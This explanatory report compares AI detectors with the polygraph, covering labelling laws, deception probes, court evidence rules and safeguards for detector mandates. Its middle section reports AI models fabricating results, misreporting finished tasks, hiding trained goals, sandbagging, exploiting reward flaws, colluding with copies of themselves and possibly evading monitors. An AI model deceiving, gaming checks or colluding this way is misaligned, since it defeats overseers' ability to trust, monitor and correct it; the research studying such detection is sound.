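| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Text, images, audio, video | Yes | No, optional under the code |
| California AI Transparency Act | Images, audio, video | Yes | No |
| India's 2026 rules | Realistic images, audio, video | Yes | In effect, when large platforms check users' declarations |
| China's labelling measures | Text, images, audio, video | Yes | Yes, when a platform detects other traces of AI |

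The Indian and Chinese rules come closest to the old polygraph mandates, because they attach an official consequence to a detector's result without setting a maximum error rate. A label is usually a milder consequence than losing a job, and under China's wording viewers can at least see that the platform is unsure. But platforms handle enormous numbers of files. If a platform checked ten million genuine videos with a detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent, it would label 100,000 as suspected fakes. Some could show a crime or a protest, and the people who filmed them would then have to convince viewers that the events happened.

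## Can a model's internals show whether it is deceiving us?

An AI model's internal activity can help reveal that it is lying, but not yet reliably enough to prove that it is honest. Researchers have built detectors that read this activity and catch most lies a model tells on instruction. The same detectors do much worse on models trained to hide something. Researchers also struggle to determine which of a model's false statements are lies.

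Models sometimes mislead their users. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) mentions an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that made up search results the user could not check, and OpenAI's o3, which claimed to have finished tasks it had not done. A developer who suspects that a model is hiding something worse, such as a goal of its own, can question it, but a deceptive model would presumably deny it. An interpretability-based audit also looks for evidence inside the model.

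### How a deception probe works

The most common tool for this is a linear probe. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to work out what to write next. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

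score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + c

Here the a's are the activations for one token at one layer, the w's are the weights, and c is a constant. A higher score means the activations look more like those of a deceptive reply.

To find the weights, researchers need examples of honesty and deception that differ in as little else as possible. Casademunt and colleagues used 306 pairs of examples. In one pair, the first instruction tells the model to give accurate information and the second tells it to give false information, but the reply to both is "The world's largest mammal is the blue whale." Because the replies are identical, any difference in the activations must come from the instructions. The researchers record the activations and compute the weights that best separate the honest examples from the deceptive ones.

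The probe scores a reply by averaging the scores of the reply's tokens. The researchers run the probe on thousands of ordinary replies, which they assume are honest, and set the cut-off so that the probe flags 1 percent of them.

Like an AI lie detector used on people, the probe learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data. Here that might be a sign that the model has been told to say false things, and a model with a secret goal may never show that sign.

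### A result that shrank

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published the best-known probe of this kind in 2025. It reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The researchers cautioned that the cut-off was unstable, because small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly alter the share of deceptive replies caught.

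At the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work (*Did you lie?*, 2026) and found a discrepancy in how Apollo's code set the cut-off. The code pooled the scores of single tokens from all the ordinary replies, when it should have averaged the scores within each reply first. This made the cut-off too low, so it flagged more than 1 percent of ordinary replies. With the correct calculation, the share of lies caught in a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96 to 73 percent.

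Cooney and colleagues could find the discrepancy because Apollo had released its code. Outside scientists could never check the polygraph studies that American agencies did not release.

### Ten lies in a million replies

Suppose a company runs the corrected probe on a million replies, ten of which are deceptive. The probe flags about seven of the ten, along with about 10,000 honest replies, or 1 percent of them. Fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct. Even if the probe caught 96 percent of deceptive replies, only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

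These false alarms do less harm than those in polygraph screening, because nobody loses a job when a probe flags an honest reply. The company can also run a second detector on the flagged replies. If it caught 80 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the honest replies, about six lies and 100 honest replies would remain, few enough for a person to read. But this works only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, and detectors trained on similar examples may well be wrong about the same replies.

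An auditor often wants to know something broader, such as whether a model has any hidden goal. Nobody knows what share of models have one, so nobody can calculate how likely a positive finding is to be right.

### Models trained to hide something

Cooney and colleagues ran the largest test of how well detectors work across different models. They asked 31 models that anyone can download, the largest about 500 times the size of the smallest, trivia questions that the models could answer correctly. They instructed the models to be honest in some cases and gave them a reason to lie in others. All four detectors they tested tended to do better on more capable models, which is encouraging because the most capable models could do the most harm by deceiving people.

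The researchers then built 13 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. One acts as though its user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of "went". Another makes deliberate mistakes in mathematics, but only when the question is in English.

The table compares the detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. Random guessing scores 0.5.

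| Detector | What it uses | Models told to lie | Models trained to hide something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | Activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations as the model answers that question | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | How strongly the model favours yes or no on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Judge | A second AI model's reading of the first one's written reasoning and reply | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.82 |

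Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The judge did best partly because the researchers kept only cases in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief. The judge would have much less evidence if a model left the belief out of its written reasoning.

Apollo's probe still tended to score lies above honest replies on the trained models (AUROC 0.75), but the cut-off set on ordinary conversations no longer separated the two. A developer could choose a better cut-off using known lies from the same model, but an auditor who already had those would have little need for the probe.

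*Liars' Bench* (2025), an earlier collection of tests by Kretschmar and colleagues, also found that Apollo's probe and the unrelated-questions method did little better than guessing in many settings.

### Learning the setting instead of the lie

A detector can do well on familiar lies by learning to recognise the situations in which they occur. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) collected about 200,000 examples of models lying or telling the truth in 12 settings, including some where a model pretended to be bad at chess or changed a correct answer to agree with the user. The researchers then trained models on half the kinds of lie to judge whether they had lied, and tested them on the other half.

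The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, barely better than asking a model that had received no such training. A detector trained on models that denied being able to do one task also worked on models that pretended to be bad at chess. But detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never recognised deliberate underperformance.

These detectors answered a question about a conversation without reading activations, so their failure isn't direct evidence against probes. The direct evidence comes from a July 2026 contest in which 19 teams competed to detect lies by AI models. EleutherAI, a research group that took part, tested five linear probes on many sets of examples. Each probe gave backwards results on at least one unfamiliar set, scoring honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

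Other results are more encouraging. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on Qwen models also recognised deception in two other model families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2. It worked across languages and across different ways of getting the models to lie. This suggests that different models may represent deception in partly similar ways. But the researchers had prompted the models to lie, and the UK results show that probes can do much worse when models have been trained to deceive.

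### Deceiving without lying

A model can also mislead people without stating anything false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives a human example from an American court case. A lawyer asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but it hid that he had held Swiss accounts himself.

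Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one, and one that was misleading but not false. For a question about what a hippopotamus eats, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. He tested probes trained to tell true statements from false ones in three small models. The probes flagged 79 to 84 percent of the false answers but only 47 to 57 percent of the misleading ones. They also flagged 18 to 28 percent of the honest answers.

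Training the probes on short dialogues instead of isolated statements raised the share of misleading answers they caught to between 64 and 83 percent. It also reduced false alarms, though on two of the three models the probes caught fewer outright lies. The probes' tendency to miss misleading answers therefore seems to depend partly on their training examples. But Berger wrote the misleading answers himself, and a capable model could mislead people with subtler ones.

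### What would count as a lie?

Every accuracy figure for these detectors depends on someone having labelled the lies correctly. A false statement from a model may simply be a mistake, so to call it a lie, researchers have to show that the model believes otherwise.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody yet has enough clear examples of AI deception. They are most concerned with strategic deception, in which a model tries to achieve something by creating a false belief. They describe three ways researchers can mistake other behaviour for it.

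A model that appears to be deceiving someone may be acting on reflex. A stick insect fools predators without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may just be reacting to the name. Researchers can look for a plan by changing what the other person appears to know. A model that planned to deceive would have little reason to keep giving a wrong answer to someone who seemed to know the right one, but a reflex would continue.

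The model may also be playing a part, and an actor who says something false on stage isn't lying to the audience. In one widely used test, the instructions cast the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president that everything was secure, but also described its own posture and expression, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would probably write such instructions, it often guessed an AI researcher.

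Finally, the instructions may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and then found it very hard to get it to admit that it was Gemini. If the instructions had changed its belief about itself, its claim to be Qwen was an error rather than a lie.

They treat a model as having a belief if assuming so helps to predict what it does. By that standard, the best evidence that a model is lying is that it acts against its own words. The model that denied knowing its user's gender but used feminine French verb forms meets this standard fairly well, although its behavior was inconsistent. On questions unlike those in their training, the UK team's gender models behaved as intended 60 percent of the time in one version and 78 percent in the other.

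Cooney and colleagues point out that this kind of proof is circular. Researchers can show that a model holds a hidden belief only if they can detect it. Their tests therefore leave out the best-hidden beliefs, much as polygraph studies based on confessions leave out guilty people who never confess.

Even ordinary labels are often doubtful. When Hopkins and colleagues had another AI model review their labels with full information about each case, about a quarter of the labels changed. A similar check by Cooney and colleagues contradicted 34 percent of the labels for lies in one part of *Liars' Bench*.

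A model's own confession doesn't prove that it is deceiving us either. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, a model that many earlier studies had used, about four hidden habits that nobody had trained it to have. It gave false confessions to 18 to 20 percent of the questions. Two newer Qwen models did so at most 2.5 percent of the time.

### Lies that nobody staged for a test

Casademunt and colleagues avoided some of these problems by studying models that their developers had trained to censor. China's Qwen3 models often give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but they occasionally give correct ones. The correct answers suggest that the models have the information and usually suppress it.

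The researchers tested two of these models on 90 questions. Their probes were trained on the simple statements described earlier, which had nothing to do with Chinese politics, but could still tell many of the censored answers from truthful ones. The researchers also showed each model its own answer, as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. On the smaller model, the probe did about as well as this method. On the larger model, the probe did worse than asking, which worked almost as well as having an uncensored model check the answer.

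The results depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question. When they asked the smaller model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate, it answered yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

This is some of the best evidence that a probe can detect lies that nobody staged for an experiment. But the researchers left out answers that were hard to classify, which makes any detector look more accurate, as leaving out inconclusive results does for the polygraph. Censorship may also be more like a trained reflex than a plan, so a probe that detects it might still miss a model that conceals a goal and adapts its story to each questioner.

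### The case for looking inside

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's deception team, 2026) gives the strongest argument for reading a model's internals. To maintain a lie across many conversations, a model has to track both the truth it is hiding and what it has claimed instead, so that information must exist somewhere in its activations, even if its answers don't reveal it.

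FAR.AI, a research organisation, trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny that it had this goal. When questioned about its goals, the model admitted this one only if the questioner gave a password. An auditor who asked enough physics questions might still notice the word, which makes the example less convincing. But a goal that rarely affected the model's answers would be much harder to find this way.

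A second AI model that checks the first one's answers could also collude with it. FAR.AI built a model that judged other models' answers accurately but approved dangerous answers about biological weapons when they came from a copy of itself. A linear probe has no goals that could lead it to collude, because it is only a weighted sum of the first model's internal activations.

Auditing exercises offer some support for this argument. In 2025 Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in the software that scored its answers during training, and to refuse to admit it. Several teams then tried to discover the hidden objective, and according to FAR.AI the team that could only question the model failed. FAR.AI also took part in an exercise in which investigators could not identify deliberately underperforming models from their answers alone.

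Later comparisons are less favourable to tools that read a model's internals. *AuditBench* (2026) describes 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as loyalty to a particular country, that they don't admit to when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Tools that read internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that generated a wide range of questions and examined the answers.

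In the July contest, EleutherAI's best method scored an AUROC of 0.926 from text alone and 0.945 with access to internals. In the text-only method, a small AI model answered each question itself and then looked for false claims in the other model's answer, so the method depended on the checker knowing the truth. EleutherAI doubts that such a checker would be much use against a model that knew far more than it did, or one that misled people by leaving things out of a long report. Access to internals could help most in those cases, but researchers also have the fewest reliable examples of them.

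### A clue or a guarantee

One way developers could use these detectors is to treat a flag as a reason to look more closely, alongside other tests. The detector would then only need to lead investigators to misbehaviour more often than chance would, and it wouldn't matter much whether that misbehaviour was lying or something else. Cooney and colleagues consider this use plausible.

The more ambitious use is in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In it, a developer might claim that there is less than a 5 percent chance that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of the developer's control. To support that claim with a lie detector, the developer would need to know how often the detector misses lies by models that are trying to hide them. No study has measured this well enough, and Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods fall far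 short.

A probe that detects no deception could give false reassurance, as Aldrich Ames's two passed polygraph tests did. A developer that took the result as proof of honesty might pay less attention to what its model was doing.

### OpenAI's outside assessors

AI companies have begun to give outsiders more access to their models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how leading developers promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees in September 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would work inside the company.

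Only Goodfire's role centres on model internals. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for Goodfire's interpretability researchers to analyse models and help monitor and debug their training. The researchers' findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will publish some.

The others will rely on a wider range of evidence. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from the organisation will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind such attempts.

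OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases, so it matters what the assessors may publish. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may still tell readers how these limits affect its conclusions. The National Research Council heard of agencies suppressing polygraph research, and a right to report such restrictions would make suppression harder to hide.

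Another concern is whether the assessor is independent. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, which is backed by Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. An assessor that could be bought by the company it assesses, and is backed by that company's competitor, has interests in the result besides accuracy, though neither relationship shows that its findings will be biased.

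OpenAI says the programme fulfils promises it made under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz notes that nobody forced the company to do it, but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than that promise.

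The pilot is therefore voluntary, unlike the polygraph tests that Congress ordered at the Energy Department. But federal agencies had chosen to use the polygraph for decades before that order, and by then many officials trusted it.

### Better experiments, the same missing cases

Researchers can test an AI model in ways that no polygraph examiner could test a person. They can put a question to many copies of the model, changing one word at a time. Each fresh copy has no memory of the earlier tests, whereas John Tillson, the Pentagon official who failed three polygraph tests, may have been more frightened each time. Nobody can turn a loyal employee into a spy to test the polygraph, but researchers can give a copy of a model a known flaw and check whether an auditor finds it.

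Researchers have already used these advantages to expose failures that might otherwise have taken years to discover. But the advantages don't give them examples of a highly capable model that developed a harmful goal during ordinary training and lies to protect it. A planted flaw may leave different traces from one that arises by itself, just as a volunteer's lie about a mock theft may differ from a spy's lie about treason.

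A capable model might also recognise when researchers are testing a detector on it. Cooney and colleagues warn that it could tell easily detected lies during the test and save subtler ones for later. The detector would then look more accurate than it was. They did not train any of their models to evade the detectors, so their results don't show how well the detectors would work against a model that tried to.

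FAR.AI expects models to have difficulty evading probes, because suppressing the internal patterns that a probe reads tends to make a model less capable. In its own experiments, it found surprisingly little evasion during one common kind of training. Researchers can test this further by training models specifically to fool a detector and counting how many succeed, whereas polygraph researchers could never recruit enough trained spies for a comparable experiment.

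## How should courts treat the output of an AI detector?

Courts should treat a detector's output like an expert's opinion and keep it from the jury unless the side offering it can show how often the detector is wrong on similar material. American federal rules clearly require proof of reliability only when a human expert presents the result. A proposed rule would extend this requirement to AI output offered without an expert, but the drafting committee put the proposal on hold in May 2026.

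Courts have excluded polygraph results partly because judging honesty is the jury's job, and that reason applies equally to an AI lie detector. It applies much less to software that checks whether a recording is genuine, since experts have long testified about whether signatures are forged. The main question about that software is how accurate it is.

### Software without an expert

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever calls an expert witness must convince the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury and rests on sufficient facts or data, and the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case.

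Judges already apply such standards to experts who rely on software they don't understand. In 2025 a federal court in Delaware excluded a damages expert's opinion partly because he couldn't explain how a commercial tool had scored the importance of patents. In a 2024 New York case, an expert had checked his figures with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot but couldn't remember what he had asked it. When the court tried Copilot, the same request produced a different figure each time.

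But a party can also offer software output through a witness who only ran the program, or with a certificate instead of a witness. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, concluded that Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply in those cases. The rule against hearsay probably doesn't help either, because it exists to let lawyers cross-examine whoever made a statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

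The remaining requirement is authentication, which usually takes only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party offering it claims. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman whose mail kept disappearing posted herself an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, and followed it to the defendant's home. She couldn't explain how it worked, but she had first tested one by posting it to her brother. A federal appeals court accepted this as enough. In the May agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), Daniel Capra, the law professor who prepares the committee's memos, objects that such a low standard could also let in untested AI output.

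Her test was sensible because she knew where her brother lived and could see whether the tracker was right. Someone who uploads a disputed recording to a detector can't check the result against a known answer.

### The proposed rule and its critics

The committee responded by proposing Rule 707, published in August 2025 in the Judicial Conference of the United States' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025). Judges would apply Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony from a human. The rule would exempt "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers and electronic scales.

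The committee held two hearings in January 2026 and received more than 70 written comments. Of the 59 that arrived by the February deadline, three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

Many critics thought the rule covered too much. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, pointed out that the rule didn't define "machine" and that a computer printout is literally machine-generated. The committee responded with a new draft that covers only "artificial intelligence", as defined in a 2020 federal law, and drops the exemption for simple instruments. The new draft didn't satisfy the Justice Department, whose representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said that many tools commonly used in court may combine AI with other technology.

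The foundation also argued, in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence, because setting out how to get software output admitted without an expert might prompt more lawyers to try. The new draft therefore ordinarily requires an expert to explain to the judge how the system produced its result. In exceptional cases, other proof could be enough, such as validation studies showing a low error rate.

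Even then, the expert might never appear before the jury. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* raises the problem of how an opponent could test such evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. The committee suggests that judges warn jurors that machine output can be wrong. A warning is a weak substitute for cross-examination, but an expert isn't a complete safeguard either. Walter Summers vouched for his own pathometer as an expert witness in the Kenny case.

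Other opponents thought the existing rules were enough. According to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association called the proposal redundant because the rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Shapiro said that judges could demand an expert under their general powers and that the problem had yet to appear in court. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of software that analyses a phone's contents to identify the owner's key contacts. She said that under current law a judge could admit the software's conclusions through a non-expert without applying Rule 702.

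Roth's argument is stronger. Judges today can demand proof of accuracy but don't have to, so a less careful judge may not ask for it. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* also supports the rule, on the ground that AI output often works like expert testimony.

Some commenters wanted separate standards for AI. Capra answered that the same software would then face one test when an expert relied on it and another when no expert did.

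On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the new draft for comment yet, and told its parent committee in June. It planned to hear from AI specialists and trial lawyers at a conference that October in Boston (PolicyRisk, *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*). The project now seems to be losing momentum. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" it, amid worries about the burden on lawyers and disagreement over how to define AI. Even in May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that no version could take effect for more than three years.

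Bellin says the states haven't agreed on a solution either. Colorado's evidence committee put the federal proposal on its December 2025 agenda. In Canada, Ontario is drafting civil court rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, as Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*.

Rules of evidence would not protect people before trial, because police can act on a result that a jury may never hear, as they can with the polygraph. In *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), a man sued the St. Louis police after he was arrested and jailed largely because of a mistaken facial recognition match. The judge let him pursue a claim that the department had failed to train its officers.

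### When someone claims a recording is fake

The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), which it is holding in reserve. Under the draft, anyone who claims that generative AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If they do, the side offering the item must convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

The second step would raise the current standard. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a federal judge in Virginia accepted a disputed phone recording because a witness who knew the defendant's voice identified it, but a good voice clone could fool such a witness.

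The first step is meant to stop people from dismissing genuine evidence by calling it fake. New York's highest court split four to three on this problem in *Matter of M.S.* (2026), a family case involving videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The majority held that nobody had properly authenticated the videos. It reasoned that furniture matching the real room proved little, because fakes often reuse real details. Judge Singas dissented, objecting that the other side had offered no evidence of fabrication and that anyone who alleged a deepfake could now force an opponent to hire an expert. An Iowa appeals court took her approach the same year, refusing to exclude a video that a defendant had claimed, without support, was fake.

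It is unclear how urgently courts need the rule. In a Federal Judicial Center survey, only 15 of the 931 federal judges who responded had encountered a deepfake challenge, but that count leaves out any fakes that nobody noticed. One respondent described a defendant who admitted fabricating audiovisual evidence that had led to another person's indictment.

Several committee members argued that courts have always dealt with forgeries. The law professor Edward Cheng argues that as fakes become common, jurors will learn to trust recordings less and rely more on the witness who presents them. Capra replies that many jurors could be fooled in the meantime.

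Either side in such a dispute could offer a detector's score, the challenger using a high one as evidence of fabrication and the other side a low one as evidence of authenticity. So far, judges have mostly relied on other things. Capra's April 2026 memo for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules describes seven recent cases involving deepfake claims, and in his account none was decided by a detector's score. In one of them, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California judge dismissed a housing lawsuit after noticing that a supposed witness in a video spoke in a monotone and that her lips didn't match her words. The video file's data also listed a phone model too old to have made the video as the plaintiffs claimed. The judge suspected other exhibits but said the court lacked the time, money and expertise to examine them.

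That shortage could make a cheap detector tempting. Orion Newby's lawsuit over his essay gives courts little guidance, because the court decided it based on the university's procedure.

### Testing an 86 percent score

Suppose a tenant sues her landlord and offers a voice message in which he threatens her. He says somebody cloned his voice. His assistant uploads the message to a detection website, which rates it "86% likely to be AI-generated". The landlord wants the assistant to tell the court about this rating.

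The judge first needs to know what the detector's score means. Suppose independent tests show that the detector gives scores this high to 80 percent of cloned messages and 10 percent of genuine ones. If half of all disputed messages are cloned, a message that scores this high has an 89 percent chance of being cloned. If only one in 20 is, the chance is about 30 percent. Nobody knows what share of disputed messages are cloned, so an expert should report only that such scores are eight times as common among cloned messages as among genuine ones. The judge can then weigh that with the other evidence.

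Those error rates also have to come from similar recordings. The new draft of Rule 707 comes with questions for judges, including whether the training data represent the people involved and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. The tenant's message may be short and noisy, and a messaging app may have compressed it. Detectors have done much worse on fakes from social media than on older test collections. A useful check would be to run the detector on messages that the landlord admits sending through the same app, because the 86 percent means very little if the detector flags those too.

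The court should next ask whether anyone can reproduce the result. The website may have updated its software since the assistant used it, so the landlord should provide the original file, the software version and a record of every test he ran. If he tried five detectors that each wrongly flag 10 percent of genuine messages, and their errors were independent, a genuine message would have a 41 percent chance of being flagged at least once. New Mexico addresses the same problem by requiring parties to disclose a witness's other polygraph tests on the matter.

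The committee also lists whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system and whether the opposing party has access to it. If a company refuses to let the tenant's expert test its detector, the court has only the company's own claim about the error rate.

The landlord probably can't explain why the software produced a figure of 86 percent, and its developers may not be able to either. Under the committee's draft, a judge should usually exclude output that nobody can explain, unless validation studies show a low error rate. That seems right. The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig ask whether people would rather board an untested aircraft with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or an aircraft that has completed 100 flights but comes with no explanation. But a good record is reassuring only about similar conditions, and people who make fakes keep changing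 their methods.

Finally, the expert has to explain how the general error rate applies to this message and consider innocent explanations for the score, such as compression or noise reduction. The assistant can't do any of this. Under the new draft of Rule 707, the judge should keep the score from the jury. Under current law, the judge could still exclude it, but the outcome would depend more on which judge heard the case.

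The score might still matter under the deepfake draft, which doesn't expressly require a challenger to prove a detector is accurate before using it to trigger an inquiry. If a judge accepted the score alone, the tenant would have to show that her message was probably authentic. She could let an expert examine her phone, where a genuine message should have matching entries in the app's database and backups. But she might not be able to afford an expert, and could lose real evidence of a threat because of a false alarm. A judge should therefore require a known error rate even at this first step.

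Courts would need to treat a low score with the same caution. If half of disputed messages were fake, a message that passed a detector with the error rates above would still have about an 18 percent chance of being a clone. An AI company's watermark in the message would be much stronger evidence than a high or low detector score.

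## What safeguards should a law that relies on a detector contain?

A law should require people to rely on a detector only after independent testers have measured how often it is wrong in the setting where officials will use it. The law should then expire unless later evidence supports keeping it. Courts can already demand an error rate before a jury hears a detector's score, but border agencies, employers and online platforms can often act on a score without asking for its error rate.

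Judges kept the polygraph out of most trials, but it spread through police work and job vetting instead. Drawing on this history, the law professor Marion Oswald expects machine learning to "expand to fill whatever gap is available", especially where companies stand to profit. She proposes separate standards of scientific validity and relevance for each use, such as investigating crimes or supervising offenders, and a ban on uses that are still experimental. The standards would also govern how officials present results, so that they do not present a person's resemblance to past offenders as a prediction about that person.

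Her proposals do not specify how much evidence is enough or who should judge it. The safeguards below are more specific, and most address a failure in the polygraph's history. They are meant for any mandate, meaning a law or binding rule that requires the use of a detector or gives its result legal or disciplinary effect.

| Safeguard | How a statute could word it |
|---|---|
| Validation first | No agency may use the detector until a published study has measured its errors on the people and in the conditions for which the agency intends it. |
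| Independent testing | A body with no financial or operational interest in the detector must design and run the study. |
| Published error rates | The agency must publish the sensitivity and false positive rate for each affected group, the expected base rate and the resulting positive predictive value. |
| An open threshold | The minister must set the cut-off by regulation and state how many misses and false alarms to expect. |
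| No decision on a score alone | No official may act against a person without evidence that would justify the decision if the score did not exist. |
| Notice and appeal | The agency must give the person the result, the data behind it and the software version, and someone who took no part in the decision must hear any appeal. |
| No credit for a pass | No agency may reduce another check because a person or product has passed. |
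| Verified outcomes | The agency must report how many flags and passes proved correct, and may count an admission only if other evidence confirms it. |
| Retesting | Approval covers one version of the detector and lapses when the detector, or the thing it examines, changes materially. |
| Expiry | The mandate ends after three years unless the legislature renews it after receiving an independent report on its accuracy and effects. |

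### Evidence before the mandate starts

GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Transportation Security Administration had started its behaviour-spotting programme at American airports without first checking the science (GAO, 2010). A validation study followed in 2011, but the officers who screened passengers knew whether the programme or a random procedure had selected each passenger, which may have influenced the results. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) concluded that the study could not show that the programme worked.

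In 2015 Congress withheld $25 million from the agency until the agency reported its evidence, but did not require an outsider to find that evidence sound before the money was released. The agency reported that August. Two years later, the agency cited 178 sources for a shortened list of 36 behaviours. GAO found valid evidence in only three of those sources, which supported eight of the behaviours. The agency ended the separate programme that year, a decade after it began.

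Before an American laboratory reports any patient's result from a newly adopted diagnostic test that the Food and Drug Administration has already cleared, federal rules require it to show that it can match the manufacturer's accuracy and to check that the manufacturer's normal ranges suit its own patients. In 2016, a council of scientists that advised President Obama proposed a similar approach for forensic science. It wanted controlled studies, run by people with no stake in the outcome, to show that a method such as fingerprint comparison is accurate. It also wanted proof that the particular examiner can apply the method.

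Neither model transfers perfectly. A biopsy or the passage of time usually shows who had a disease, but a border agency may never learn who lied. If there is no way to find out whether a detector's results are correct in a particular use, nobody can validate it for that use, and the mandate should not take effect.

The closest working model for AI detectors is Britain's Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can order a platform to use software that finds terrorist material or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA). The software must first meet accuracy standards approved by a minister. The UK government published these in September 2026 as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content*.

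Under the draft standards in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), assessors grade the developer's answers to a set of questions. Robust evidence earns five points, evidence with notable limitations earns one, and missing or misleading evidence earns none. A detector needs 80 percent of the available points for measured performance and at least 40 percent for each other objective, such as reducing bias.

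The 80 percent refers to the quality of the developer's evidence, not the detector's accuracy. For example, a developer with robust answers to four of five performance questions and no answer to the fifth would score 80 percent. The draft requires developers to measure the false positive rate but sets no maximum. That is more than Congress required of the polygraph, but a mandate that can cause someone to lose a job or a visa should include a maximum.

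Ofcom had also considered having assessors run the detectors on test files, but decided against requiring this for now because of legal, technical and cost concerns, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). The legal difficulty is unusual, since few organisations may lawfully hold images of child abuse. But Ofcom accepts that even if it told developers which files to use, there would be "no straightforward way to know" whether they had tested honestly. This is a strong argument for independent testing wherever the test material is legal to hold.

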